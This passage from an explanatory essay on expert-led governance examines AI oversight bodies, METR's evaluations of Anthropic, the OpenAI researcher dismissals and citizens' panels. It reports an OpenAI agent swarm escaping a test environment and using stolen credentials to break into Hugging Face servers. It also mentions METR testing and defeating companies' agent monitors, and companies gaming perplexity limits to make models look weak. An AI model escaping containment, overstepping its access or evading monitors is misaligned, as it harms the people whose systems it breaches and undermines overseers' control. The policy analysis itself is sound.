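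**Shared responsibility.** A technocratic government usually needs the support of rival parties, which leaves discontented voters with few opposition parties to choose from. This may affect elections more than the presence of experts does. The Greek results look like an extreme version of the Italian ones, even though most of Papademos's ministers were politicians. In Germany, the two largest parties governed together from 2013 to 2017 without technocrats. Their combined vote share then fell from 67% to 53%, and that of the far-right Alternative for Germany rose from 5% to 13%, though the arrival of about a million refugees in 2015 also helped the party.

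Spain is again the most useful comparison. It had a banking crisis, severe cuts and mass unemployment under a party government with an absolute majority. Its two main parties' combined share of the vote fell from 73% in 2011 to 51% in 2015, and Podemos, a left-wing populist party founded in 2014, won 21%, close to Five Star's result in 2013. A populist surge of this size can therefore happen without technocrats, but they may still have made a difference in Italy, where the surge came sooner.

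A better test would take the 371 elections in the turnout study, replace turnout with the populist vote, and compare elections that followed equally severe crises and equally deep cuts but different shares of technocrats in the cabinet. Researchers would also need to measure how strong the populists were before the technocrats took office, and whether the main parties were governing together.

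## Expert-led governance of artificial intelligence

No country has appointed a technocratic government to manage artificial intelligence (AI), so there are no election results to judge one by. But unelected experts already make many of the most important decisions about AI. Most of them work for the companies that build it. Others advise governments, test AI systems or investigate accidents.

An accident in the summer of 2026 made their role a political issue. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

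### Who the experts are and what they can do

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research for governments but cannot require anyone to act on it. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

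The panel can also react quickly to events. It published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September, and concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the UN climate panel's assessments, which each take six to seven years, leaving time for extensive review.

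The European Union's AI Act gives experts a more formal role through a panel of independent scientists, who can send an official alert to the European Commission when they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides how to respond. It can demand documents, test the model and, in serious cases, restrict it or take it off the market.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests new models, but companies take part voluntarily. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also relied on voluntary agreements. After the break-in, British MPs planned to ask the companies whether testing before release should be compulsory, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).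 The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions.

Private evaluators do some of the most detailed work. The best known is METR, an American non-profit that has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so the same few specialists serve both governments and companies. METR has no legal powers and sees only what companies agree to show it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

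AI companies have the most power. They decide what to build, how to test it, when to release it and which of their findings outsiders may publish. Their executives are unelected specialists whose decisions affect the public, but they are not technocrats in the usual sense because they hold no public office.

### Whom the public trusts with AI

The Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in 2025.

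| Share who said this | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| They feel more concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| They have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| They have little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
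| They worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 58% | 56% |

Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will do good, but they largely agree about whom they distrust to manage it. Experts' views also differ by employer. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in AI companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. People inside companies may know more about the safety work done there, they may overrate their own employers, or doubters may avoid working there.

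When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies. In the same survey, 80% wanted rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought the government or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm.

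These results resemble Bertsou's experiment in seven countries, in which people wanted experts to design policies but were mostly indifferent to whether experts made the final decision. Somebody can want independent experts to test AI systems without wanting them to decide how the economy uses those systems. The surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in, so opinions may have changed.

### Do people agree on the aim?

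In the formal models, experts do best when the goal is clear and stable. Part of AI policy has such a goal, because hardly anyone wants people to lose control of AI. The UN panel defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender that control.

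People disagree much more about how fast to develop AI, and experts cannot easily settle the question. In an invented example, a year's delay would cost 500,000 lives because new medicines would arrive later, while losing control of AI would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of losing control by more than one chance in 16,000. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Even people who agreed on the figures could disagree about the decision, because patients would suffer a definite loss to protect everyone from an uncertain one.

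In Pew's survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. A committee of AI researchers might give little weight to unemployment because most of its members don't expect job losses. The researchers could be right, but they are less likely than clerks or translators to suffer if they are wrong.

Even bodies that aim for neutrality find it hard to keep politics out. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The criticism is about wording, and Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, went beyond technical findings when she said that the forces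 driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). She may well be right, but voters and parties are entitled to dispute that judgement about companies and markets.

Experts have a stronger claim to judge whether a system is under control than to decide how fast AI should develop or who should pay for the disruption.

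### Can outsiders check the results?

Bond investors judge a new finance minister within days because they can see the budget and have money at stake. Outsiders trying to judge an AI company often lack comparable information.

The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, a process that could eventually become too fast for people to keep up with. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

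METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the overall acceleration.

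Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said publication could speed up other AI developers' work. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers must rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

Elected politicians have also been denied access. When the House of Commons business committee asked for the full version of METR's report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in a letter with the same title. He asked for a copy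 in confidence by 11 December and argued that a case for withholding material from publication did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions if it could not have happened without them, but thought the US Congress should see everything and subpoena the company if necessary.

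An assessment can be useful even when some evidence is missing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put the figure just below 2 and said it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outside evaluator, the public would have known only that the figure was less than 2.

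METR has also openly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism may have influenced this, but the timing alone does not prove it.

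OpenAI's November proposal would have AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a number everyone could check, as the shared measure of capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

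Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. The model reads a passage one word at a time (in practice, often fragments of words) and gives a probability to each possible next word. For a passage of n words, perplexity is 1 divided by the nth root of the product of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives the four actual words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

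Anyone with the model and the passage can repeat this calculation, so perplexity looks like an AI equivalent of the inflation rate. In Anthropic's reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan published the company's scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

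Kaplan's objection is serious, because companies under a limit would have a reason to make their models look weak. They could train a model less on text prediction and build up its abilities at the later stage, so its perplexity would stay above the limit while it became much more dangerous. Flint shows the risk of judging officials by one number. Kaplan's company would be subject to any such limit, so it has an interest in the choice of measure, but so does OpenAI.

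Even a good measure of AI capability would not show whether the experts had succeeded. A central bank can compare inflation with its target each month and correct its mistakes. A body that aims to prevent a single irreversible disaster might look successful every year until it failed. It would have to learn from smaller accidents and near misses, which outsiders can study only if companies report them.

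### Are the experts independent of those they oversee?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should not depend on income from any one company. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

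Bot Mutiny reports two other details from the assessment. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but stopped the check before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic had also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR disclosed both facts, but a statutory auditor could have insisted on finishing the check.

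The terms can also change from one engagement to the next. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It did not use the veto and made no redactions. Its later policy is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. These standards are sensible, but because they are voluntary, the company can relax them.

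The OpenAI dismissals show how much a company can affect an outside investigation through its own staff. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

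The fired OpenAI safety researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, believes OpenAI put its short-term interests before safety. The three wrote to the company's safety committees, and Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

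Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the three did wrong. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules for how staff share them, and employees who broke those rules could sincerely believe they had acted for safety. But if staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will tell evaluators less. An investigator would depend less on the company's goodwill if the law granted a right to interview employees and protected those employees.

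Public bodies have similar problems. Four of the UN panel's 40 experts work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest.

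Banning everyone with industry ties from AI governance would exclude most of the people who know the most capable systems best, because they have usually worked on those systems. Governments deal with the same problem in banking and medicine by requiring experts to declare their interests, withdraw from some decisions and wait before moving between government and industry. These rules limit personal conflicts of interest, but AI companies would still hold most of the information.

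### Can anyone remove them, and does their mandate end?

Parliament can dismiss a technocratic prime minister, and many technocratic cabinets last less than a year. The experts with the most power over AI face no comparable limits. Boards and shareholders can replace a company's executives, but voters and legislators cannot. OpenAI's proposal would not change this. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman do accept that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

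The power to remove experts is also less useful when no one can reverse their decisions. A new parliament can restore a pension, and Flint eventually switched back to Detroit's water, but no government could easily recall an AI model that people had already copied around the world.

Ending an expert body's mandate over AI is also difficult. Papademos's cabinet had to complete a debt exchange and a loan agreement, so everyone could tell when its work was done. Nobody can say when the transition to advanced AI will be over, so a body created to manage it could keep claiming, perhaps correctly, that the most dangerous period was still ahead. Legislators could give its powers an expiry date, after which the body would have to argue for their renewal.

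### The case for more expert power, and for less

Speed is one of the best arguments for giving experts more power. If AI progress has doubled in pace, a law that takes two years to pass will be passed after as much progress as used to take four years. A specialist body could update its rules in weeks. The UN panel describes a related dilemma, that policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. However, experts do not always act quickly. In early 2020, Sweden's disease specialists waited for better evidence while finance officials acted without it.

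A second argument for expert-led governance is that overseeing AI is technically difficult. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, and later three weeks at OpenAI with a researcher from another organisation, trying to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. They found previously unknown weaknesses at both. Few legislators or journalists could have done this, and voters would not have noticed the weaknesses, so politicians would have had little reason to fund the search. According to the pandering models, appointed officials are better suited to this kind of work.

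The need for secrecy can also justify relying on experts. Some information about AI would help criminals or hostile governments, and some would help rival companies develop AI faster. A few trusted evaluators can examine this information without publishing it. This is a reason to limit publication, but a parliamentary committee can also read documents in confidence, as Byrne requested and as legislators who oversee intelligence agencies already do. Companies also have a commercial interest in secrecy, so someone else should decide which of their secrets would be dangerous to reveal.

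One argument for giving experts less power is that people disagree about what AI policy should achieve. If specialists decided how fast AI should spread through the economy, they would be choosing which workers lose their jobs and which patients wait for treatment. They would also come from a profession that is much more optimistic about AI than the public and has close ties to the industry it would oversee.

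Resentment is a real danger but harder to measure. No study has isolated a populist backlash against technocrats, though turnout tends to be somewhat lower after governments that include many of them. An AI authority could lose trust more easily than a finance ministry, because many people expect AI to make them worse off and did not ask for it. If the authority approved a system that later caused mass unemployment, voters might blame it for a decision they had no say in. Strict rules could also cause resentment, for example among patients waiting for an AI-designed drug.

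### What citizens' panels on AI have concluded

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to show what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. Organisers choose participants at random or to match the population, give them information, let them question experts, and ask for their views after discussion. Several have dealt with AI, mostly on a small scale.

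In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries in England spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Jurors seem to have accepted unexplained decisions when everyone wanted the same outcome, but not when a person might need to contest the decision.

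The People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the British public to events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. They recommended a global body to govern AI and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre. The panel was too small to represent the country, but its recommendations show that citizens who want stronger institutions may also want a role in them.

In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll about chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After discussion, participants tended to accept chatbots that behave like humans or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it. Participants had a say in how chatbots should behave but not in whether Meta should build more powerful ones.

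In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics, such as race and disability.

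Participants in the vote largely agreed that AI should be impartial, but statements putting the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, did not win enough support from both sides. The organisers left those statements out, which worked for training a chatbot, but a government that had to choose between the two positions could not do the same.

None of these exercises asked a large, representative group how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. Participants also could not make anyone follow their recommendations.

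### Advising, deciding within a legal mandate, or governing

| | Experts advise | Experts decide within a legal mandate | Experts govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | Elected politicians | The legislature, in advance | The experts, with parliament's consent |
| Who checks the experts | Politicians and anyone who reads the advice | Courts, legislators and auditors | Parliament, if it can understand the evidence |
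| How their power ends | Politicians stop listening | Terms expire or the law changes | Parliament dismisses them |
| Closest example | UN scientific panel | Central bank | Monti's cabinet |
| Main danger | Politicians ignore urgent warnings | The mandate covers the wrong thing | Experts settle political disputes as if they were technical ones |

When experts only advise, elected politicians remain responsible for decisions, and most people seem comfortable with that. But ministers can ignore good advice, as Boris Johnson did in September 2020, or follow bad advice without questioning it. Companies also control much of the data that AI advisers need, a problem epidemiologists did not have. An advisory body with a legal right of access to company records and staff would be much stronger than one that has to ask permission, even if it could not give orders.

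In the middle design, a legislature decides what risk is acceptable and a specialist body judges whether each AI system meets the standard, much as medicines regulators decide whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. This could fix the main gap in OpenAI's proposal, since the law would name the body that checks companies and set penalties for breaking the limits. Anthropic also wants legislation. According to White's letter to the committee, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, to keep people involved in their development.

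The companies would then try to influence the law, and they know far more about AI than legislators do. A national regulator also could not stop companies abroad. OpenAI argues that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and says it lost ground to competitors when it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. This argument supports international agreement, but companies can also use it to resist any rule their competitors don't have to follow.

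A cabinet of AI experts could act fastest and coordinate taxes, employment policy, defence and safety rules. It would also have to make political choices that knowledge of AI does little to prepare people for. An AI researcher in charge of pensions might do no better than Flint's finance specialists did with the city's water. The cabinet's record would be hard to check, most qualified candidates would have industry ties, and its task would have no obvious end.

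The middle design needs something definite to measure. Safe AI has no equivalent of an inflation target, and in early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about how to measure AI's capabilities.
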